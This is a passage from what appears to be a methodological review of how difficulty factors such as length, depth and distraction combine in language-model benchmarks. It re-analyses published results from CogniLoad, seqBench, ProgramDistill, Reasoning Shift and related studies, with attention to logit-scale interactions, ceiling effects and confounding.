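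For this to work, the experimenter must be able to change each factor without changing the others. This is difficult with real contracts, because longer ones probably also contain more irrelevant clauses. It is easy with a puzzle generator or with software built from interchangeable parts. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) uses factorial designs to find out which part of an AI system matters most. The system tested in the study answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. The study crossed three retrieval settings (one of them no retrieval), three language models and a final processing step that was either on or off, and ran each of the 18 combinations on the same 50 questions. The final step was a dummy that returned the answer unchanged, and the analysis correctly found no effect for it. Experiments on task difficulty could include the same simple check. The analysis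 also found an interaction between retrieval and model. On a scale from 0 to 2, the largest model scored 1.13 without retrieved documents and the smallest scored 0.36, and better retrieval narrowed the gap. The best combination averaged 1.78, so a ceiling effect may account for some of the narrowing.

The usual analysis is a regression with a *product term*. For length *L* and clutter *C*, each coded 0 at the easy setting and 1 at the hard one, it is

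ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*L* + β₂*C* + β₃*LC*

The product *LC* is 1 only in the long cluttered cell, so β₃ measures, in logits, how far that cell departs from the sum of the separate effects. Suppose a model gets 95% of the hypothetical puzzles right at the easy settings and 85% right with either factor alone. β₃ is then zero if the model gets 63% right with both factors, and about −0.5 if it gets 50% right. Even when β₃ is zero, the effects in percentage points differ from cell to cell, so Qin and colleagues report what the logistic curve alone would produce next to their estimated interactions.

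Each cell also needs repeats. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the sampling error) is 9.5 percentage points with 10 puzzles and 3 points with 100. The repeats can be different puzzles with the same settings or several runs on one puzzle. Different puzzles are better for estimating a cell's accuracy, because puzzles with the same settings still vary in difficulty. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary on the same puzzle.

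### Testing only some of the cells

The number of cells in a full design grows quickly as factors are added. A *fractional factorial* design saves money by testing only a chosen subset of them. With length, clutter and depth at two settings each, there are eight cells. A half fraction could consist of puzzles that are only long, only cluttered, only deep, and all three at once. To estimate the effect of length, the experimenter compares the two long cells with the two short ones. But clutter and depth are either both low or both high in the long cells, while exactly one of them is high in each short cell. The same comparison therefore measures the interaction between clutter and depth. Statisticians call the two effects *aliased* because the experiment can estimate only their combination, and more data from those four cells would not separate them.

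Testing a small fraction of the cells works only if the experimenter already knows that certain interactions are negligible, which is often what the experiment is meant to find out. Larger fractions require weaker assumptions. With five two-level factors, a well-chosen half of the 32 cells can separate all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions, as long as there are no interactions among three or more factors. Covering arrays also use few cells, but they are designed to find failures rather than estimate effects.

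Another way to reduce the number of model runs is to work in stages. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, varied the size, magnification and number of image patches that GPT-5 received from tissue slides. They also varied whether the model saw all patches together or judged each separately, with a majority vote deciding the answer. They first ran all 72 combinations on only 100 slides, 20 from each of five datasets. They carried forward one effect, the advantage of showing the patches together, and treated everything else as exploratory. Then they varied the other three factors on the full set of 934 questions. In the small run, the cancer-grading data had shown what looked like a large interaction between patch size and the way of combining patches. The second stage could not test this interaction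 because it always showed the patches together.

### Why an interaction takes more data

Suppose each of four cells has *n* puzzles, and the score on a single puzzle has variance σ². The main effect of length is the difference between two averages of 2*n* puzzles each, so its variance is σ²/(2*n*) + σ²/(2*n*) = σ²/*n*. The interaction is a difference between two differences, which combines four averages of *n* puzzles each, so its variance is 4σ²/*n*. Its standard error is therefore twice that of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction of the same size as a main effect takes four times the sample.

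With accuracy around 70% in every cell, an experiment needs about 165 puzzles per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of 10 points requires about 660 per cell. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, and detecting one of 5 points would require about 2,600 per cell.

On the logit scale, the number of puzzles needed also depends on accuracy. The estimated logit for a cell with *n* puzzles and accuracy *p* has a variance of about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 100 puzzles, that is a standard error of 0.2 at 50% accuracy and 1.0 at 99%. A hundred puzzles at 99% accuracy therefore give about as precise an estimate as four at 50%.

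### The CogniLoad grid

*CogniLoad*, the study with the puzzles about people's changing clothes and habits, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Kaiser and colleagues cross three controls:

| Control | Settings | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic difficulty *d* | 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 | People, attributes, possible values, and the maximum number of conditions and changes per statement |
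| Length *N* | 20, 50, 100, 250 | Number of update statements |
| Relevant share ρ | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95% | Share of statements that change the person in the question |

The irrelevant statements are real updates to the other people, worded the same way as the relevant ones. A model can rule them out only by checking whether their conditions apply to the person it is tracking.

The grid has 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 cells. Kaiser and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models on 100 puzzles per cell, or 14,000 puzzles each. They ran the other nine models, including all those from OpenAI and Google, on only 10 puzzles per cell.

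Length reduced accuracy the most. Averaged over the other two factors, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 82% with 20 statements to 26% with 250, and only gpt-5 and o3 stayed above 50% at the longest setting. By *d* = 5, 12 of the 22 models were below 50%. Most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant, and better at both extremes. Apart from running out of space, the most common mistake was to give a wrong value for the right person, which suggests that models had lost track of the updates.

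The three settings are independent, but raising *d* adds people, attributes, values and conditions all at once, and makes each statement longer. The experiment can therefore show that *d* interacts with length, but not which of these changes is responsible.

### What the main effects predict

The 2025 preprint of the study fits a regression without product terms to each model separately:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β_d *d* + β_N log₁₀ *N* + β_ρ ρ + β_ρ² ρ²

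The squared term lets accuracy fall and then rise again as the relevant share increases. For Qwen3-32B the coefficients are 7.22, −0.29, −2.75, −3.21 and 2.75, with ρ written as a fraction. At ρ = 0.5 the last two terms together contribute −0.92. For *d* = 1 and *N* = 20, the logit is then 7.22 − 0.29 − 3.58 − 0.92 = 2.43, or a success rate of 92%. The four corners of the grid come out as follows:

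| | 20 statements | 250 statements |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 92% | 36% |
| *d* = 10 | 46% | 4% |

This table has no interaction in logits, by construction. In percentage points, the two factors seem to weaken each other, because subtracting both separate losses from 92% would give minus 10%, and the table has 4%. If each factor instead removed a fixed proportion of the successes, the success rate with both factors would be 18%, and 4% would look like a severe combined failure.

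These figures are fitted values, since Kaiser and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the whole grid, including its corners. Testing whether the formula can forecast combined failures would require fitting it without, for example, the cells that are both long and difficult, and then predicting those cells. The formula is slightly off even as a summary of the existing data. Averaged over all difficulties and relevant shares, its values for Qwen3-32B are about 79% at 20 statements and 22% at 250, while the actual scores were 82% and 26%.

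Kaiser and colleagues also convert each model's coefficients into 50% thresholds by setting the logit to zero and solving for one factor while holding the others at their averages. Qwen3-32B's threshold is 54 statements for length and 4.1 for difficulty.

A single length threshold doesn't show how much the limit changes with difficulty. At ρ = 0.5, the same formula puts Qwen3-32B's threshold at about 154 statements when *d* is 1 and about 17 when *d* is 10. Each extra unit of difficulty lowers the threshold by about a fifth, even without any interaction between difficulty and length. An evaluator who knows only that the threshold is 54 would trust the model with 40-statement puzzles at *d* = 10, where the formula predicts a 27% success rate.

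Some of the thresholds lie outside the range the study tested. Those for gpt-5 are 383 statements and a difficulty of 14.8, and o3's difficulty threshold is 19.1. The generator has only 12 attributes, so it couldn't produce puzzles at either of those difficulties.

The threshold for the relevant share has a more serious problem. Kaiser and colleagues define it as the minimum share of relevant statements that a model needs to stay at 50%, so a small value indicates resistance to distraction. But a U-shaped curve can cross 50% while falling as well as while rising. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has the lowest threshold in the study, 0.16, so it appears to be the most robust model. According to its coefficients, however, it is above 50% when fewer than about 16% of the statements are relevant and below 50% at higher shares, which means it gets worse as distractors are removed.

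### Difficulty and length together

The preprint leaves interactions to future work, but the conference poster by Kaiser and colleagues reports them. Difficulty and length were super-additive in 17 of the 22 models, difficulty increased the harm from distractors, and gpt-5 and o3 showed no detectable interactions. The poster doesn't give the sizes of these effects or the scale on which they were measured. Since the study's regressions use logits, "super-additive" most likely means that performance on long, difficult puzzles, measured in logits, fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. That would be a stronger finding than a steep fall in accuracy, which the nonlinear relation between logits and accuracy can produce without any interaction in logits.

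As in the Tower of Hanoi example, accumulated errors would produce the same pattern if difficulty raised the risk of a mistake on every statement, and errors could easily accumulate in state tracking. The pattern therefore doesn't show that length and difficulty overload a model in some special way. Refitting the results with ln(−ln *p*) in place of the logit would show whether accumulated errors leave any of it unexplained.

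The experimental set-up can also create an interaction. Kaiser and colleagues limited the prompt and answer together to about 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that hit the limit as wrong. The reasoning required grows roughly with the number of statements times the work per statement. A model that writes 60 tokens per statement at low difficulty and 200 at high difficulty would need 1,200 or 4,000 tokens for 20 statements and 15,000 or 50,000 for 250, so only the long, difficult puzzle would exceed the limit.

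Google's models come close to this pattern. At 250 statements, gemini-2.5-pro ran out of tokens on 268 of 350 puzzles and gemini-2.5-flash on 280. These overflows account for more than nine in ten of their errors at that length. Kaiser and colleagues report that gemini-2.5-pro overflowed on only 10 puzzles at *d* = 1 across all lengths. So at 250 statements it overflowed on at most 10 of the 70 easiest puzzles and on at least 258 of the other 280. At 20 statements it never overflowed at any difficulty. Difficulty and length clearly interact here, but they do so by pushing the model past a token limit that the experimenters set. The result is relevant to anyone who deploys the model with the same limit, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the puzzles with more tokens.

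The limit can't explain super-additivity in all 17 models that showed it. Seven of the 22 models tested exceeded it on fewer than 3% of their longest puzzles, including Qwen3-32B, which did so once in 3,500. At least four of these seven were super-additive, because only five models weren't, and two of those five, gpt-5 and o3, are not among the seven.

### Guessing on the longest puzzles

The weaker models raise another problem. An attribute has three possible values at *d* = 1 but about ten at *d* = 10, so a model that has lost track and picks a value at random will do worse on difficult puzzles for that reason alone. The scores of Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest of the Qwen3 models in the study, are close to what random choice would give:

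| Difficulty *d* | Random choice | Qwen3-1.7B, all lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 7 | 13% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

The regression nevertheless gives this model a highly significant sensitivity to difficulty. At 250 statements, most of the other models are also close to chance, scoring between 20% and 30% when random choice would average about 20% across the five difficulties. The formula's 4% for Qwen3-32B in the hardest corner is implausibly low, since guessing alone would do better.

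A guessing rate that changes with difficulty can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose a model solves 80% of short puzzles and 10% of long ones, whatever their difficulty, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy on short puzzles is 87% at *d* = 1 and 82% at *d* = 10, a gap of 0.4 logits. On long puzzles it is 40% and 19%, a gap of 1.0. Difficulty seems to reduce accuracy more on long puzzles, although it doesn't affect how many puzzles of either length the model solves. Conversely, if difficulty greatly reduces how many short puzzles the model solves and the model guesses on all long ones, the factors will seem to weaken each other. A regression that included the guessing rate for each difficulty would correct both errors.

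### The two models without an interaction

The poster says the absence of interactions in gpt-5 and o3 is consistent with "near-separable processing", meaning that these models handle the different kinds of load almost independently. But the experiment had little chance of finding an interaction in either model. Each was tested on a tenth as many puzzles as the open-weight models, which makes standard errors about three times as large at the same accuracy. They also rarely failed. Of gpt-5's 105 errors, 84 were on puzzles with 250 statements and only one was on a puzzle with 20. Estimating how difficulty interacts with length requires knowing how much difficulty matters on short puzzles, and one error in 350 attempts is too few to measure that.

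Comparing only the four corners of the grid illustrates the difference. Averaged over the relevant share, gpt-5 had 70 puzzles in each corner and Qwen3-32B had 700. If gpt-5's true accuracy on short puzzles is 99.5%, the standard error of its interaction is at least 2.4 logits, so an interaction would have to reach almost 5 logits to be significant. For Qwen3-32B, at the accuracies the formula predicts, the standard error is about 0.26 logits. A regression on all 140 cells is more precise for both models, but it can't make up for the information missing from the short puzzles.

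Super-additivity was sometimes detectable even with a small sample. Nine of the 22 models were tested on only 10 puzzles per cell, and at least four of those nine were super-additive, since only five of the 22 weren't. This suggests that the ceiling matters at least as much as the number of puzzles. Newer models would probably be at ceiling over even more of the grid, so the first step in testing them would be to make the puzzles longer, not to add more puzzles.

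On average, gpt-5 and o3 stayed well within the token limit, as the poster also states. But according to the error counts in the preprint, gpt-5 ran out of tokens on 29 of its 70 puzzles with *d* = 10 and 250 statements, and o3 on 21. At lower difficulties the two models ran out six times in total, always at 250 statements. The limit therefore determined about 40% of gpt-5's results at *d* = 10 and 250 statements, the combination that matters most for detecting an interaction.

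### Why distractors have a U-shaped effect

Changing the relevant share ρ at a fixed length affects both how much a model has to filter out and how much it has to keep track of. In a puzzle with 100 statements, raising ρ from 5% to 95% removes 90 distractors and adds 90 updates to the person in the question. The poster attributes the U-shape to competing effects of this kind, whose balance varies between models.

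Competition between relevant and irrelevant statements produces a U if the first few statements of each type lower performance the most. If every relevant statement instead lowered performance by a fixed number of logits, and every irrelevant one by a smaller fixed number, performance would change in a straight line as one type replaced the other. Suppose the total drop in logits is *a* times the logarithm of the number of relevant statements plus *b* times the logarithm of the number of irrelevant ones, in line with the regression's use of log *N* for length. Performance is then lowest at ρ = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 50% if *a* and *b* are equal and 33% if *b* is twice *a*. This matches the range where most models did worst, though other explanations would fit as well.

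One of them is a shortcut, because the answer is always the value set by the last relevant statement that changes the attribute in question. If 95% of statements are relevant, a model can find the last statement that mentions a change to that attribute, copy the value and be right about 95% of the time, however long the puzzle is. Few models can have relied on this at 250 statements, because most scored poorly there at every ρ. But puzzles with a high share of relevant statements don't always require the tracking they are meant to test.

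All this makes it harder to interpret the finding that difficulty increases the harm from distractors. In the preprint's graphs, the U deepens as *d* rises, partly on the left side, where accuracy falls as ρ goes from 10% to 25%. Distractors become fewer over that range, so they can't be the cause. A cleaner test would keep the number of relevant statements fixed and add only irrelevant ones. The CogniLoad grid already contains the cells for this. Puzzles with 20 statements at ρ = 25%, 50 at 10% and 100 at 5% all have five relevant statements, with 15, 45 and 95 distractors. Another three cells have 25 relevant statements, with 25, 75 and 225 distractors. Comparing these cells at each difficulty would show whether greater difficulty makes a model easier to distract.

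## Other experiments that cross length, depth and distraction

CogniLoad uses one family of puzzles, so the interactions it found may be specific to those puzzles. Other researchers have increased similar kinds of load in logic programs, mazes, web applications and exam questions. Their experiments rarely test every combination of factor levels, and most of their evidence about interactions is indirect.

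### When depth and length rise together

A program in the language Prolog is a list of facts and rules. One rule might let employees use a system if they have security training and approval, and another might state what approval requires. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, asked eight models whether a query follows from such a program. The depth of a query is the number of rules on the longest chain between it and the facts. The models answered nearly all the shallow queries correctly, but beyond depth 10 most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, scored 67% at depth 20.

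The programs contained only rules that the proof needed, so deeper queries came with longer programs. The median length was 133 tokens at depth 0 and about 62,000 at depth 22. To see which factor lowered accuracy, Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on depth and the logarithm of length. Taken at face value, the results for the four models that they later retested suggest that depth hardly mattered. The coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and the depth coefficient was not statistically significant.

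But depth and length had a correlation of 0.97, which makes the standard errors of both coefficients about four times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. With such data, a regression can separate the factors only by using programs that are unusually long or short for their depth and small differences in the shape of the two curves. The team therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked queries of depth 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 about each one, so that every program length was tested at every depth. In these data both factors mattered, with coefficients of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth.

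Each coefficient is the change in logits per standard deviation of its factor, and the standard deviations differ between the two experiments. The estimated loss per level of depth is about 0.02 logits in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. Breaking the correlation made the estimated effect of depth about five times as large.

The second design has its own confound, because raising depth at a fixed length also leaves less irrelevant text, as raising the relevant share does in CogniLoad. A query of depth 0 needs only one fact from the program, while a query of depth 10 needs all of it. If irrelevant text makes the task harder, the −0.36 understates the effect of depth.

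Together, though, the two experiments come close to a cleaner test of distraction, one that adds only irrelevant material. A depth-4 query came with a program of about 350 tokens in the first experiment and about 2,600 in the second.

| Depth | Accuracy with only the needed rules | Accuracy in a shared program | Loss in logits per doubling of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% | 0.69 |
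| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.61 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies and the median program lengths. It would rise if irrelevant rules did more harm to deeper proofs, but it doesn't. Allowing for lucky guesses changes the numbers but still produces no steady rise. The comparison is rough because 99.1% represents only seven errors in 800 answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues didn't fit a product term, which would be the proper test. As far as they go, the data suggest that the effects of depth and distraction add up in logits.

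Two details complicate the depth effect. Two of the four retested models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, failed mainly by running out of output tokens, even at depth 10 and with a limit of about 82,000. Some models also did worse than their low scores suggest. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It also rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, which counted as correct, but only 11% of those answers identified the missing fact. A model that rejects every query scores 50% on a balanced test, so these scores are at the floor.

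### Noise in mazes

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) describes mazes in plain sentences. Bob has to reach Alice, but some doors are locked and the keys are in other rooms. The three main factors are the number of actions in the solution, the number of locked doors that force a detour, and the noise ratio, which is 1 when there are as many distracting statements as true ones. Success fell roughly as exp(−*L*/*L*₀), where *L* is the number of actions and *L*₀ is a constant for each model. This is the *p*ⁿ model in another notation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an *L*₀ of 85.7, or 98.8% reliability per action.

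The generator can combine the factors freely, but the main experiments vary one at a time. For solutions of 40 to 60 actions, Ramezanali and colleagues added locked doors without noise and, separately, added noise with the number of keys fixed at two. Noise lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success from over 70% to about 20%. Only one comparison, for Llama 4 Maverick, crosses solution length with noise and with the order of the statements. They conclude from it that high noise and thorough shuffling can be "more detrimental than either factor alone". That is true of any two harmful factors, so it isn't evidence of an interaction.

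According to the appendix, distractors can describe connections or keys that don't exist. A model has no obvious way to tell these statements from true ones, and it gets no credit unless its route matches the intended solution exactly. Part of the drop in performance could therefore come from false information rather than the amount of text.

The most informative result is that when Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, its first illegal move tended to come earlier in problems with longer solutions. Ramezanali and colleagues report that a mistake at step 5 is much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. The mazes were all the same size, so the longer problems didn't have much longer descriptions. A constant error rate per step can't explain this, and Shojaee and colleagues saw something similar in Tower of Hanoi. The fitted exponential curve, which assumes a constant error rate, predicts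 50% to 63% success for solutions of 40 to 60 actions. But the noise experiment started from over 70% at those lengths, so success must start higher than the curve and fall faster later.

Noise also made the first errors occur earlier. If noise raises the risk of an error at every step, accumulated errors alone would make noise and length interact on the logit scale, as in the Tower of Hanoi example. The published analysis doesn't estimate this interaction.

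### Repairs that depend on one another

Puzzles let researchers set each factor exactly, but few people use models to solve them. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes features from the code of 26 working web applications and tests whether a coding agent can restore them. The agent can use an intact copy of the application in a browser but can't see that copy's source code. The features form chains. In a project-management application, for example, a user has to create an account before creating a board, and a board before editing a card. *Restoration depth* is the number of features removed along one chain. A repair counts only if the whole recorded sequence of user actions works again.

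Average success over nine models fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8. A model that repaired each feature independently with 83.4% success would complete eight repairs 0.834⁸ = 23.4% of the time. That figure is close to the observed 23.1% only by a coincidence of averaging over the models.

| | One repair | Eight independent repairs (predicted) | Depth 8 (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 64% |
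| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 72% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 51% | 32% |

The three strongest models all did worse than would be expected if repairs were independent. Averaging separate predictions for each of the nine models gives at least 33%, about ten points above the observed result. Chained repairs seem to be harder than the same number of separate ones.

The amount of added difficulty is uncertain, because there were only 50 tasks at depth 1 and 25 at depth 8. For example, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on single repairs might be 94.6%. A model with that rate has a 6% chance of a perfect score on 50 tasks, and its predicted success rate at depth 8 is the observed 64%. The features in the deep tasks may also be harder than the 50 tested singly. Kim and colleagues built the deep tasks by combining single-feature ones, so they could check this without new tasks. Running those single-feature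 tasks would give a separate prediction for each chain.

Deeper tasks also came with longer prompts. The median prompt per step grew from 47,500 tokens at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8. To find out whether this explained the decline, Kim and colleagues compared runs with similar average prompt sizes:

| Average prompt per step | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Loss in logits, depth 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
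| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% | 2.7 |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% | 2.4 |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 1.4 |

Success falls with depth in every band, so prompt length alone can't explain the drop. Most of the growth in prompt size happened by depth 4, but success kept falling after that. Both observations support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that depth has its own effect.

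In the last column, depth appears to do less harm when prompts are long, which would be the opposite of super-additivity, but the table can't show how depth and length interact because nobody set the length of these prompts. They grew as the agent worked, and an agent that needs more than 120,000 tokens per step to restore a single feature has probably run into trouble. Such runs would lower the depth-1 score in the longest band and make the later decline look gentler. That score may also come from very few runs, since 54.5% is what six successes in eleven would give. When Kim and colleagues compared runs on the same task, longer prompts went with slightly better results (a correlation of 0.11). The table is still useful for ruling out one explanation of the decline.

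### More fields and more options

Real work can also become harder because it draws on several kinds of knowledge. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations that combine one to four scientific fields. It distinguishes direct failures, where combining fields makes a question harder, from indirect ones, where problems build up over the conversation, for example because the model relies on an earlier mistake.

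Gong and colleagues compared models' performance on the first question in a conversation, where no earlier answer can have gone wrong. Models did worse on first questions that combined fields than on those from the separate fields, and the gap widened as the number of fields grew. This supports a direct effect of combining fields, although the questions themselves also differed.

The evidence for the indirect route is weaker. Gong and colleagues grouped conversations by how their difficulty and mixture of fields changed from turn to turn, and found more failures when either fluctuated. They traced these failures to error accumulation, sudden breaks in reasoning and confusion between fields. But they define error accumulation as a sustained decline in performance, so a conversation that shows it will almost certainly count as a failure. A better test would be to replace the model's earlier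 answers with correct ones and check whether its later answers improve. They acknowledge that their analysis is not a full causal study.

They also report that performance declines faster as fields are added, but their figures don't consistently show this. When another model judged the answers, average accuracy was 37.1% with one field, 33.0% with two, 29.0% with three and 26.8% with four. The losses were 4.1, 4.0 and 2.2 points, and the last is also the smallest when measured in logits. For the six large models, the success rate over whole conversations with definite answers fell from 38.7% to 28.1% when a second field was added, then stayed at about 27%.

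Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, made exam questions harder by recombining the answer choices. They took questions with four options and one right answer, turned the options into numbered statements, and wrote new options that combine them, such as "I or II is true" or "III and IV are both false". The model has to select every correct combination. Someone who knows the original answer can work out the correct combinations mechanically.

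Liu and colleagues report accuracy losses of 31% to 56% across twelve models, but their results table shows losses from 26 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 56 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The accuracy of thirty graduate-level volunteers fell only 4.5 points, from 84.0% to 79.5%.

The contrast with people is striking, but its size is hard to interpret because the two groups took different tests. The volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both formats, so they could reuse what they had worked out the first time. The models' two scores come from different sets of questions, because the team converted 539 questions and left another 1,461 in their original form. The models' tests were also adaptive, meaning that each question depended on the answers so far, so the percentage correct depends partly on which questions came up. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

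The converted questions vary in how many options are correct and in how complex the options' logic is. Accuracy was 31.2% when one option was correct and 12.4% when several were. In the hardest tier, accuracy was 52.1% for options stating that exactly one statement is true and 33.4% for options with several negations. Liu and colleagues write that multiple correct options cause more difficulty as the logic gets more complex, but they report the two factors separately. Showing this would require accuracy for each combination of the factors.

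They found that in 58.3% of responses to the converted questions, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though it had identified others as valid in its reasoning. If added load makes models stop too soon, it could make them fail at many different kinds of task together.

### Does irrelevant text cut reasoning short?

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems. All five models wrote less reasoning than they did without the plays. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning, for example, fell from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had about the same effect as Shakespeare on the two models tested with both.

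Much of the missing reasoning was checking. On a set of easier problems, with irrelevant text in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's reasoning before its first candidate answer was only 12% shorter (698 tokens instead of 797), but its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. To test whether the irrelevant text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% of the time with 128 tokens of it, and 46% of the time with 16,000. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt.

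This could make distraction more harmful on hard problems, which presumably benefit more from a second look. Rodionov and colleagues ran two models 50 times on each of 30 problems, with and without the plays, and sorted the problems by the model's accuracy without the plays. The loss occurred mostly on medium and hard problems.

This experiment did cross irrelevant text with difficulty, although difficulty was measured for each problem rather than set by the experimenters. But the comparison is in percentage points, so the same loss in logits on every problem would also look concentrated on the harder ones. The results reported so far don't rule that out. With 50 runs per problem, there should be enough data to make the comparison in logits, at least where accuracy isn't too close to 0% or 100%.

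Two further experiments suggest that shorter reasoning causes only part of the loss of accuracy. In the first, the team took reasoning written with the plays in the prompt and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again."

| | Plays in prompt | Extra check, plays kept | Extra check, plays removed | No plays at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
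| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

When the plays were left in, the extra check recovered about one point. Removing the plays let Gemma recover most of its loss, but Qwen still recovered less than a quarter of its loss. Irrelevant text seems to make checking less effective as well as less common.

In the second experiment, Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples padded with irrelevant material. The training kept the model's reasoning near its usual length but did little to protect its accuracy. When they added irrelevant text, the reasoning shortened only from 2,869 tokens to 2,806, but accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before training. When they added 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation instead, accuracy fell by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before training.

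In seqBench's mazes, noise lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 50 points, but the model wrote roughly the same amount. A model can easily dismiss Shakespeare as irrelevant, whereas it has to consider a false statement about a door because it looks just like a true one. Shortened reasoning may therefore explain lower scores only when the added text is obviously irrelevant.

### Less effort than the parts would get

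Models can also write less per problem when the prompt contains no clutter. Rodionov and colleagues gave five models two unrelated olympiad problems in one prompt, and the models wrote only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as they did for one problem. They would have written about twice as much if they had treated each problem as they would on its own.

Accuracy on each problem fell by between 10 and 20 points. Qwen3.5-27B solved 74.5% of the problems on their own, so we would expect it to solve both problems in a pair 56% of the time. In pairs, it solved 66.8% of the first problems and 58.0% of the second. If its successes within a pair are independent, it solved both only about 39% of the time. The prediction from the separate problems was clearly too optimistic, even though neither problem had become harder. It is hard to attribute the shortfall to the problems interfering with each other, because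 they were unrelated.

The web repairs show a similar mismatch between load and effort. From depth 1 to depth 8, the amount of code to restore grew about ninefold, but the agents took only twice as many steps to observe the applications and made 3.6 times as many edits. For each missing feature, they looked at the working application about 35 times at depth 1 and 8 times at depth 8. Some of this drop is reasonable, since an agent has to learn its way around the code only once. But Kim and colleagues found that the agents left more of the removed code unrestored at greater depths, which suggests that they stopped too early. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, observed the applications far more than any other and made the fewest edits.

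That comparison between models doesn't prove that more observation would help the others. It might not, just as training Olmo restored the quantity of its reasoning but not the accuracy. An experiment that required agents to check every feature separately would be more informative, particularly if the extra checks helped more at depth 8 than at depth 1.

### Added load that does little harm

The evidence doesn't show that every extra difficulty makes the others worse, so evaluators can't simply assume the worst about untested combinations. In seqBench, completely shuffling the statements about a maze had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick, even though the solutions were 40 to 60 actions long. On programming problems, irrelevant text made gpt-oss-120b's reasoning about a third shorter, but its accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. The added text was shorter in that test, with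 prompts limited to 28,000 tokens.

The harm also depends on the model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6% both with and without them.

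## Statistical studies of naturally occurring tasks

A puzzle generator can add depth without adding length, but researchers cannot vary the two separately in a real document such as a company's annual report. To study how difficulty factors combine in real documents, they collect existing questions, measure the factors in each one, and use regression to estimate how much each factor matters. These questions are closer than generated puzzles to what people use models for, and the factors occur in the combinations found in real documents.

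However, researchers can't control the factors in existing tasks. The factors are often correlated, as depth and length were in the Prolog programs, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers also have to measure the factors, and random measurement errors usually make effects look smaller than they are. Questions that differ in one factor often differ in others that nobody measured. For example, a collection might combine calculations on long financial reports with counting questions about shorter scientific papers. If models do worse on the longer documents, the reason could be the length or the arithmetic. Because of this problem, called *confounding*, a regression on existing tasks can show that failures are correlated with a factor, but not that the factor causes them.

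### How LURCH measures difficulty

For *Beyond Context Length*, Qin and colleagues built a benchmark called LURCH from 17 existing sources. They started with 323,040 questions and kept 6,550, all about naturally occurring texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without seeing the text. Three sources, covering financial reports, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, supply 71% of the questions.

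Besides length, they measured three properties of each question:

- *Evidence scope* is the share of the text that the answer depends on.
- *Evidence dispersion* is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- *Reasoning depth* is the number of steps on the longest chain of dependent steps from the evidence to the answer.

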